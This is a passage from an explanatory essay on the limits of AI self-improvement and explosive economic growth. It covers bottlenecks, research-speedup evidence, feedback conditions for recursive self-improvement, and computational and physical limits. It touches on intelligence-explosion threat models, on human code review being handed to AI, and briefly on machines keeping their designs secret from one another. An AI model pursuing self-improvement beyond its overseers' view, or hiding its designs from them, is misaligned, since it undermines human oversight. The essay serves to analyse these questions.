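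Both estimates assume that AI can already do all the work, so they don't independently confirm that an explosion will happen. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. He also says that current systems aren't close to this and that he has failed to automate his own job. Binder gave an interview on a Forethought podcast in July 2026, and the person who shared the episode online commented that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the estimates don't apply if AI can do everything except a few physical jobs.

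Real robot production is growing more slowly on average. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that output across all types of robot doubles about every three years. Production of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025. At that pace, production would reach about 500,000 a year after five more doublings, or two and a half years. Epoch AI expects a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, to limit production to roughly that level for now, but thinks suppliers will raise the limit over the next few years.

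### Energy, materials and construction

Energy is probably the most serious physical objection. Binder estimates that building enough factories and equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. At one doubling a year, that would take two years. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy run entirely on solar or nuclear electricity would grow more slowly than one that used fossil fuels, though he expects the difference to shrink as costs fall. A reader objected that the four hours of battery storage Binder assumed isn't nearly enough to make solar power reliable. Binder agreed that more storage would be necessary and that it can be expensive.

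Readers of Forethought's essay also pointed out that the need for solar energy lengthens the shortest possible doubling time. Suppose a solar panel takes a year to collect the energy needed to make another panel. Even if panels went straight into use and the economy spent all its solar power on making more, the number of panels would take about eight months to double. Any power used for steel mills or computers would slow the doubling. One reader doubted, however, that how fast living things reproduce limits how fast machines can copy themselves, because evolution may not have found the fastest design.

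Metals seem to be a smaller problem. As mines run out of their best ores, Binder expects mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc to require two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings. He calculates that this would lower the growth rate from 0.788 a year to about 0.77, adding about a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months. But the calculation might miss a shortage of one crucial material. A reader suggested that producing today's amounts of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers could use less of both metals, but electronics depends on gold.

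Readers were more worried about chips. One argued that expanding the chip industry might be the main obstacle, if not in the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth, because the expansion would be huge, the industry is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so it could build extra capacity to make up for long delays, but he admitted that he hadn't investigated this in detail. His tables also combine many products into each industry, so the averages could hide a shortage of a single type of machine, like the shortage of precision reducers for robots.

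The time it takes to build factories also slows growth without stopping it. Suppose the existing equipment, K, produces new equipment worth 80% of itself each year, but new equipment can't start working until L years after someone starts building it. Then

dK/dt = 0.8 K(t − L)

where K(t − L) is the amount of equipment L years ago. Solving this equation for steady exponential growth gives a doubling time of about ten months with no delay, 12 months if L is three months, 17 months if L is a year, and 22 months if L is two years. Binder thinks realistic delays in a robot economy would average two to three months for construction, because builders put in most of the materials well after the work starts. If he is right, construction lengthens the doubling time by about two months at most in this simplified version.

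As equipment gets better, growth depends more on how quickly people or robots can put new machines to work. Suppose new designs make equipment ten times as productive, so that it produces eight times its own value each year. If there were no delay in putting it to work, the economy's doubling time would fall from ten months to about one. With a one-year delay, it would fall only from 17 months to about five.

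Better equipment could still make growth accelerate for a while. McNerney and colleagues noted that manufacturing costs often fall by about 20% each time total production doubles. Suppose the time the economy takes to double also fell by 20% with each doubling. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next three would take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and so on, and infinitely many would fit into five years. But if the time needed to build and install new factories kept every doubling from taking less than three months, growth would stop accelerating after seven doublings, about four years in. The economy would then grow 16-fold each year until energy, materials or something else slowed it down.

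## Does faster tool-making speed up everything else?

The estimates that an automated economy could double in about a year assume that AI and robots do all the work. If they do only part of it, the rest becomes a bottleneck, a necessary step that limits the whole process because new tools don't speed it up. Suppose the cooling AI takes ten days to design a part and the workshop takes ten days to make and test it. If better tools make designing the part 52 times faster, the design takes less than five hours, but the company still waits more than ten days for the part.

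A formula named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl covers the general case. If f is the share of the original time that goes into the part that speeds up, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. For the cooling AI, f is 0.5 and s is 52, so the company gets its part 1.96 times faster. If design had taken 80% of the time, the gain would be 4.6.

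| Share of the work that speeds up | That share is 10 times faster | 52 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 15 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 52 | No limit |

In the 80% case, the workshop's fifth of the original work now takes 93% of the time. Doubling the speed of design again would raise the overall speedup only from 4.6 times to 4.8 times, while doubling the speed of the workshop would raise it to 8.7 times. To keep improving, a tool-maker should therefore speed up the workshop, if it can.

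The formula also assumes that every part needs the same amount of workshop time. If the cooling AI needs fewer prototypes, the limit is looser than the one in the table.

### Weak links in a growing economy

Aghion and colleagues make the same argument about the whole economy. They start from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became far more productive, but people can't use cheap food in place of health care, so they now spend most of their money on other things. Growth then depends mostly on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

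The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that produces only articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size. Research can have the same problem. An AI may summarise every relevant paper in seconds, but if the next paper requires someone to move fluids between test tubes by hand, that paper will take about as long as before.

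The automated share of tasks can keep rising, and Aghion and colleagues include this in their model. In one version, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated every year, so the economy approaches full automation but never reaches it. Output grows at a steady exponential rate. People do fewer and fewer of the tasks, but in the example they still earn about two-thirds of all income because their tasks are the scarce ones.

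Amdahl's formula gives a simple version of this result. Suppose automated work takes no time at all and AI takes over half of the remaining work each decade. The possible gain is then 2 after one decade, 4 after two and 8 after three. The gain has no ceiling, but it grows at a constant rate of one doubling per decade. For growth to accelerate, AI has to take over a larger fraction of the remaining work each decade. If it takes half, then three-quarters, then seven-eighths, the gain goes from 2 to 8 to 64.

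Automating the last bit of work can add more speed than automating everything before it. If AI makes 99% of a process 1,000 times faster, the whole process becomes 91 times faster. Once AI speeds up the last 1% by the same factor, the whole process becomes 1,000 times faster. In AI research the change could be larger still, because full automation would make progress accelerate if the returns ratio is above 1. So we can't infer much about the effect of full automation from modest gains under partial automation, although they do suggest that the large gains come late.

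Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects a long delay for this reason, with growth accelerating only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. For example, people still have to decide which hypothesis to test even when a computer does the calculations instantly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Much of the benefit of automation has therefore come from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster, and that benefit continues as long as there are tasks left to move.

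Forecasts differ on how soon this will add up to something dramatic. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's estimates that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger at Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. None of them disputes that weak links slow growth, but they disagree about how long the links will stay weak, which a growth model can't settle.

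### Fifty-two times faster at what?

AI research is the best place to test the bottleneck argument, because AI companies now use their own models heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

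This is a speedup of one program, not of AI research. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the gain depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved and isn't a real-world training speedup. The comparison between models is more informative than the number 52.

Results on code that people have already optimised are much less impressive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% took them roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. METR had six AI models start from one of the most recent records, with a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, while people would have gained about 4% for that money.

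Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. The agent quickly makes the easy improvements, and people still have to make the rest. A better model can reach higher, so the outcome depends on whether each new model's reach grows faster than the low branches empty.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI, though the company thinks the true figure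 was somewhat lower.

By Amdahl's formula, nobody can become four times as productive unless at least three-quarters of their old work speeds up enormously. That is believable for someone who used to spend most of the day writing and debugging code. But people in the survey were describing their own output, and a company whose researchers each produce four times as much doesn't necessarily build better models four times as fast, because it may have no more chips to run their experiments on. All these figures also come from the company, which has an interest in how capable its models look.

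Anthropic cites Amdahl's law and says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. It thinks people's main remaining advantage is in choosing which problems to work on. To test this, it collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. A model that often notices mistakes could still save a lot of wasted work, but these results suggest it shouldn't direct the research.

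### From written code to working software

Studies from outside the AI companies give a better idea of how much of a gain remains at the end of a process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

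| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits led to only 30% more releases. More new apps also appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. If these agents free up a developer's time to finish more projects, the 30% figure is too low. Counting releases also doesn't measure any improvement in what each release contains.

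Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how well plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If it is 0, extra code is useless without extra people to check it. If it is 1 or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of people. They estimate 0.25. Their model also gives the most that unlimited output at one stage can add to the next, if people put the same effort into that next stage as before:

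(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity, which must be below 1, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. If θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, an infinite supply of code raises the next stage's output by 26%. This limit is tighter than the doubling in Amdahl's formula because in Amdahl's case people spend the time they save on the remaining work.

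People can try to relieve a bottleneck, though. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. By the tenth month, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The paper's main estimate of the increase due to AI is smaller, 1.46 times, because part of the rise happened across the whole company at the same time. The paper treats even this as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, since this one paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

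The number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company handed much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, though He and colleagues point out that their data would miss many kinds of defect.

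This supports both sides. Faster coding ran into a bottleneck, as the argument predicts, but within months the company found a way around much of it. The automated share of the work really did rise if the automated reviews are good enough. Otherwise, the company will later have to deal with bugs and code that nobody understands.

The gain also used more and more computing. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Cheap tools can still be worth using at that rate, but a self-improving system that needed twenty times the input for each 1.7-fold gain would soon slow down.

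Good experiments on how much AI speeds up developers are becoming harder to run. In an earlier trial, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. METR (2026) tried again with newer tools and said in February that the results were unreliable, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR thinks this makes the measured speedup too low and that developers probably gain more from AI than they did a year earlier.

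### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how much each improvement in AI has to speed up research to keep progress accelerating. They call the feedback self-sustaining if AI progress would accelerate with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. The condition is

r × e × c > 1

where r is the returns ratio, e is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c converts better algorithms into points. The index combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1 and c to be about 6.5, so e has to be above 0.15. In other words, each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

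To see why, suppose researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms. If c is 6.5, that adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research effort, so it will come as quickly as the last one only if the 4.5-point gain doubles that effort. If effort grows by 15% with each point, it roughly doubles over 4.5 points.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave no speedup and that the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey is accurate. This implies a gain of 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. They conclude that the feedback isn't currently strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening.

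The gap between 9% and 15% isn't large given how rough the numbers are. Cunningham and colleagues get r = 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that estimate, the same formula gives an r of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% feedback would already exceed. But if AI made Anthropic's researchers only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point, below both thresholds.

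An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the rate would be 19% a point, above the original threshold. Two figures from OpenAI give some reason to suspect such a rise. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Spending doesn't measure progress, but companies rarely pay so much for a tool that doesn't help.

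Watching for an acceleration in AI progress may not settle the question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback, for example because companies keep buying more chips. Two coauthors of the Cunningham paper wrote for METR (2026) in July that none of the evidence for particular bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

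Even if feedback becomes self-sustaining, it may not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If the system's total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use, Amdahl's law applies again, and progress stalls once the improved algorithm uses almost none. They expect AI to help most where a program can check the result with little compute, as with faster code, and least where a check takes a lot, as with a new design for a large model. So an AI might become extremely good at optimising programs while hardly improving at most of the work that people pay for.

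### Can more thinking replace computing power?

Testing a new design for a large model takes a lot of computing, and AI companies can't get more chips just by writing more code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing to train the final versions of its models, and the rest on experiments and other training runs. If research needs those experiments, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting to use the same chips.

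In this light, Yudkowsky seems optimistic in guessing that researchers who think a thousand times faster would make progress 50 times faster, even with ordinary computers. By Amdahl's formula, thinking would have to take up 98% of research time and experiments only 2%. However, the formula assumes that they would run the same experiments as before, and they probably wouldn't. They could spend what feels to them like months planning each experiment, catch errors before using any chips, and stop a bad run early.

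An AI can also reduce the computing time each experiment needs. Anthropic's test is an example, since code that trains a model in half the time lets the same chips run twice as many experiments. An AI that only writes software can therefore ease a hardware bottleneck, at least until its code runs nearly as fast as the chips allow.

How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The formula from Demirer and colleagues gives the largest possible gain from unlimited thinking with a fixed number of chips. The table assumes that 1% more thinking initially adds 0.5% to research output.

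| Elasticity of substitution | Largest gain from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If the elasticity is 0.25, fixed computing power would prevent anything like an intelligence explosion. If it is 0.9, there is still a ceiling, but progress could be enormous before reaching it. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 doesn't settle which value applies to AI research, because it concerns how well AI output replaces human effort in making software. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research from changes in the prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

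There is some evidence that thinking can't fully replace large experiments. In a project Anthropic describes, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. Even a very clever researcher who can't predict which results will transfer has to test them at full size.

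Better algorithms may also need more chips to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100, but raising A further does nothing until the company gets more chips. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their companies kept buying chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

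The world's supply of AI computing power has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and a more capable AI brings in more revenue to buy chips with. This adds a second loop, from ability to revenue to computing power and back to ability. It could keep progress going when software improvements alone would stall, but its speed is limited by how quickly chip production and electricity supply can grow.

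Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the elasticity by giving research teams inside an AI company randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive, so they also propose running the experiment with AI agents instead of human staff, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If the managers would gain almost as much from doubling the researchers alone as from doubling both, computing power isn't yet much of a bottleneck.

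## Are there limits that no tool can remove?

Some limits come from mathematics or physics and would hold for a tool-maker with any amount of money and equipment, whereas a company can ease a shortage of chips by building more. These mathematical and physical limits matter for the argument about growth only if they are close enough to stop a tool-maker soon.

### What a computer can compute

A new program never lets a computer solve a problem that was impossible for it in principle. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and showed that one "universal" machine of this kind can carry out the program of any other. Many different definitions of computation later turned out to cover the same set of functions, as *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) recounts. This led to the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that the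 set includes everything any step-by-step procedure can compute. A general-purpose computer with enough memory and time can therefore do whatever any digital tool can. For example, the cooling AI could follow the instructions in its heat program one at a time without saving them as a tool.

In practice, tools save time and memory. A modern AI chip does about 10^15 calculations in a second. A person doing one calculation a second would need about 32 million years to do as many.

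Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. The standard example is determining whether a given program will ever finish running. Suppose a tool could always do this. Someone could then write a program that runs the tool on its own code, then runs forever if the tool predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tool predicts that it won't. The tool would be wrong about that program, so no such tool can exist.

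An AI can't escape this limit by rewriting itself. However often it revises its code, including the code that does the revising, a single fixed program could simulate the whole process step by step. The AI therefore can't decide anything that the fixed program couldn't. Chien-Ping Lu proved this, and the current version of the proof is in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cite the proof in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers.

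A digital tool-maker satisfies the assumptions of this proof, but the result hardly restricts it. Lu states that the proof sets no upper limit on practical improvement, and gives the example of an AI that stores more and more answers in a table. The AI becomes fast on an ever larger range of questions, although it could already have computed every answer slowly. The proof treats instruments and outside experts as extra resources, because they can supply information that the AI couldn't have computed. But they don't remove every limit of this kind. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves a similar theorem, that for every device that infers facts about the world, including by observation, there is something it can't infer.

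Undecidability matters more in practice when an AI checks its tools. In one of Lu's examples, a program has to learn a hidden rule about binary numbers from a teacher. It queries 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary), and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers. One gives 1 when exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and the other repeats the first of the three digits. The rules give different answers for 1 (001), but a tool based on the wrong rule would still have passed all three tests.

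If the program has enough information about the form of the rule, it can work out which questions would settle the matter. But Lu proves that no general method can extract that information from arbitrary code. A tool-maker can work within this limit by building tools in a form it can check, or by accepting a small risk of error, as engineers do.

### Problems that take too long

A computer may be able to solve a problem in principle but need far too long to do it. Suppose the cooling AI has to decide whether to put a channel at each of n places in a metal block. There are 2^n possible layouts, and the AI can test a billion a second.

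| Places | Time to test every layout |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second |
| 60 | 37 years |
| 90 | 39 billion years |

The last figure is almost three times the age of the universe. A computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more places in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

Ramez Naam, cited earlier on Intel's engineers, argued that designing a mind is probably a problem of roughly this type, so each improvement would be much harder than the last and growth would gradually stop. He calculated that even if difficulty rose only with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this can't be literally right, because the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor.

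Gwern's main objection is that people rarely need the exact best answer to the hardest version of a problem. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a famously hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. They have also solved some routes exactly, including one with 85,900 cities. Chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, and computers beat the best human players at both.

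An approximate answer isn't always good enough. For example, a guess at a secret key won't decrypt a message even if 99% of the digits are right. But an attacker can change the problem. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them. Warehouse owners also changed the problem when they painted lines on the floor so that robots could navigate without good vision.

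Small gains in ability can also have large effects. By the ratings Gwern gives, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If the program had a 94% chance of winning each game, independent of the others, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

I think these points show that the existence of hard problems doesn't imply a low ceiling on an AI's ability. But they don't show that improving an AI is a problem where an approximation that takes little computing power works well. Gwern accepts that intelligence has diminishing returns to computing power, and says that anyone who wants to set a limit needs a much more detailed analysis than the theory of hard problems can provide. We still have to measure how fast the difficulty rises, as with the exponent β in the research equation.

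### Tasks with a best possible answer

Some tasks leave no room for improvement. In 2007 computer scientists proved that a game of draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so no future AI can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. Ord points out that even an ideal reasoner could lose a game it starts at a disadvantage, such as chess without its queen.

Useful tools can also be close to perfect. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them two at a time needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million, so no later comparison method could lower that number by more than about 3%. However, a tool-maker can sometimes avoid such a limit by using a different kind of method. A program that knows the items are whole numbers in a limited range can sort them without comparing them,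 which is often faster.

Prediction has a different kind of limit when a system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every day, and a forecast is useful for ten days. To get an 11th day, forecasters have to measure today's weather twice as accurately. A 20-day forecast requires measurements about 1,000 times as accurate, and a 40-day forecast about a billion times. A faster computer doesn't help, because it can't recover details that the instruments missed. Making the instruments ten times as accurate adds only about three days.

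Gwern quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. No tool could predict the swirls in a turbulent coolant months ahead, but the cooling AI doesn't have to predict them if it can shape the channel so that the coolant flows smoothly.

### Energy, speed and storage

Physics limits how much computing anyone can do with a given amount of energy and matter. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 calculations a second on 700 watts, so each takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules. If one calculation erases about a thousand bits, the chip uses roughly 240,000 times the minimum energy.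 Newer chips are a few times closer to the minimum. A computer could go below Landauer's limit if it never erased anything. Physicists have designs for such "reversible" computers, but nobody has built a useful one.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated in 2000 what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if it were limited only by the basic laws of physics. The table compares his results with rough figures for present hardware.

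| Per kilogram | Physical limit | Present hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | 5 × 10^50 | about 10^15 (an AI chip on its circuit board) |
| Bits stored | about 10^31 | about 3 × 10^16 (memory cards) |

The operations aren't quite comparable, since one calculation on a chip involves many elementary steps, but the gap is still more than 30 orders of magnitude. Nobody expects to close it, because Lloyd's computer would have to turn all its mass into energy and would be hundreds of millions of degrees hot. For storage, DNA can hold about 4 × 10^24 bits per kilogram, much more than today's memory cards, without such extreme conditions.

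The speed of light limits how well a large computer can work as a single machine. In a chip that takes three billion steps a second, a signal can travel at most ten centimetres per step. A computer the size of a building therefore has to split its work into parts that run separately for a while, and not all research can be split this way.

A tool-maker could also use more energy. People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts. If that doubled every year, as in the estimates for an automated economy, after 13 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and after 44 years the Sun's entire output. Ord notes that our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and cubic. A civilisation that spreads at a fixed speed reaches a volume proportional to t³ after t years, so its growth rate is 3/t, which falls to 0.3% a year after a thousand years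 and 0.03% after ten thousand. The speed of light therefore rules out endless exponential growth in energy use, even in an infinite universe.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses physical limits like these to derive conditions under which ability can't become infinite in a finite time. But the same limits would still allow about two billion times as much computing as now. Efficiency could double about 18 more times before reaching Landauer's limit, and energy use on Earth could double 13 times. Giving computers a larger share of the world's energy would add to that total.

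### Can a machine design a better one?

A few researchers have argued, for more basic reasons, that self-improvement can't continue. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, for example, Alexander (2019) measures a machine's intelligence by the largest ordinals it can describe. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, and there is always a larger one. To describe larger and larger ordinals, a machine has to spot a pattern and find a way to go beyond it, which Alexander takes as a sign of intelligence.

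Suppose machine S designs machine T, knows T's code, and knows that T never believes anything false in mathematics. S can then write a program that runs T forever and lists everything T would ever describe as an ordinal. Since T is never wrong, S knows that these are all ordinals, and it can describe one larger than all of them. By Alexander's measure, S is therefore more intelligent than T. He also proves that there can't be an infinite chain of machines in which each has this knowledge of the next.

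The proof assumes that both machines have unlimited time and no contact with the outside world. With unlimited time, an engineer who knew Deep Blue's code could work out by hand every move it would make, and so would never play worse than it did. The engineer would still lose a real game, where time is limited. The measure does not include speed, which is most of what a tool improves.

The argument also requires the designer to know that everything the new machine believes about mathematics is true. AI companies don't know this about the models they train, which they test and then use despite some errors. Alexander also mentions that two machines could avoid the limit by each writing half of a third one's code and keeping it secret from the other, so that neither knew the whole design. He concludes only that an intelligence explosion isn't inevitable. His result about chains rules out only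 an infinite chain, so it allows one with a million machines.

### An AI shut in with its own data

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues against Nick Bostrom's claim that an AI could rapidly make itself superintelligent. Bostrom describes the rate at which intelligence rises as the effort to improve it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If intelligence I adds to the effort and the resistance stays the same, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that resistance could also rise. For example, if dI/dt = I/(I + 9), I rises by 0.1 a year when it is 1, and never by more than 1 a year.

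To find out whether resistance does rise, he looks at prediction, which almost any kind of intelligence needs. His ideal predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as data come in. It could improve in four ways:

- It could calculate its updates more accurately, until they are perfect.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better probabilities, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
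- It could get better data, and Benthall sets no bound on this.

An AI that changes only its own software will probably stop improving at prediction eventually, but that may take a long time. With 90 yes-or-no features there are 2^90 hypotheses, and a perfect update would have to consider all of them. A computer that checked a billion per second would need longer than the age of the universe. Real systems use approximations, and we don't know how much better those could get.

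The cooling AI doesn't satisfy Benthall's main assumption anyway, because it can measure the temperature of real metal blocks and runs on computers with the parts it designed. Benthall accepts that an AI could get past the limit with more hardware and data. He adds that growth would slow if these became harder to get, and admits that his argument isn't decisive. It therefore doesn't prove that unlimited growth is impossible, and leaves open whether diminishing returns would limit it.

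A newer argument concerns language models that train on their own output. Chen and colleagues report a result by Hector Zenil that such models can't improve without limit unless they receive a supply of outside information that doesn't dwindle to nothing, or build explicit models of how things work, such as programs and equations. The revised version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), makes a narrower claim.

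A new model trained only to imitate an old model's output can at best become an exact copy. With a limited number of samples, it will probably do worse, because it will miss some rare outputs. In a simple version where each generation copies N random samples from the last, a standard measure of variety falls on average by a fraction 1/N of its current value per generation. With 1,000 samples, an average of about 37% of the variety is left after 1,000 generations.

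Zenil and colleagues then let each generation mix some outside data with the old model's output. If the outside share is 1/2 at first, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 generations, even though outside data made up just 1% of the last mixture. The error will still disappear if the shares shrink towards zero, as long as their sum grows without limit. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half the error remains forever. The revised paper therefore drops the requirement that the outside share stay above some fixed level.

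Outside information can come from sources other than people. Zenil and colleagues count sensors, experiments, programs that check proofs, and the rules of a game as such sources. A chess program can generate all its own training games because the rules, not the program's own evaluation, determine who won. Calculation can also be useful without new information. For example, a program may need to find the factors of a large number, even though the number already determines them.

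AI systems can already improve a model without a person reviewing each step. Chen and colleagues describe a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-weight model over several weeks. It chose changes to the data and methods, ran the training and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, it detected that its internal score kept rising while its results on the outside test did not, and it stopped relying on the internal score. People had set the goal and the range of options, so this wasn't open-ended self-improvement. But these arguments require a closed loop, and a loop with an outside test is not closed in that sense.

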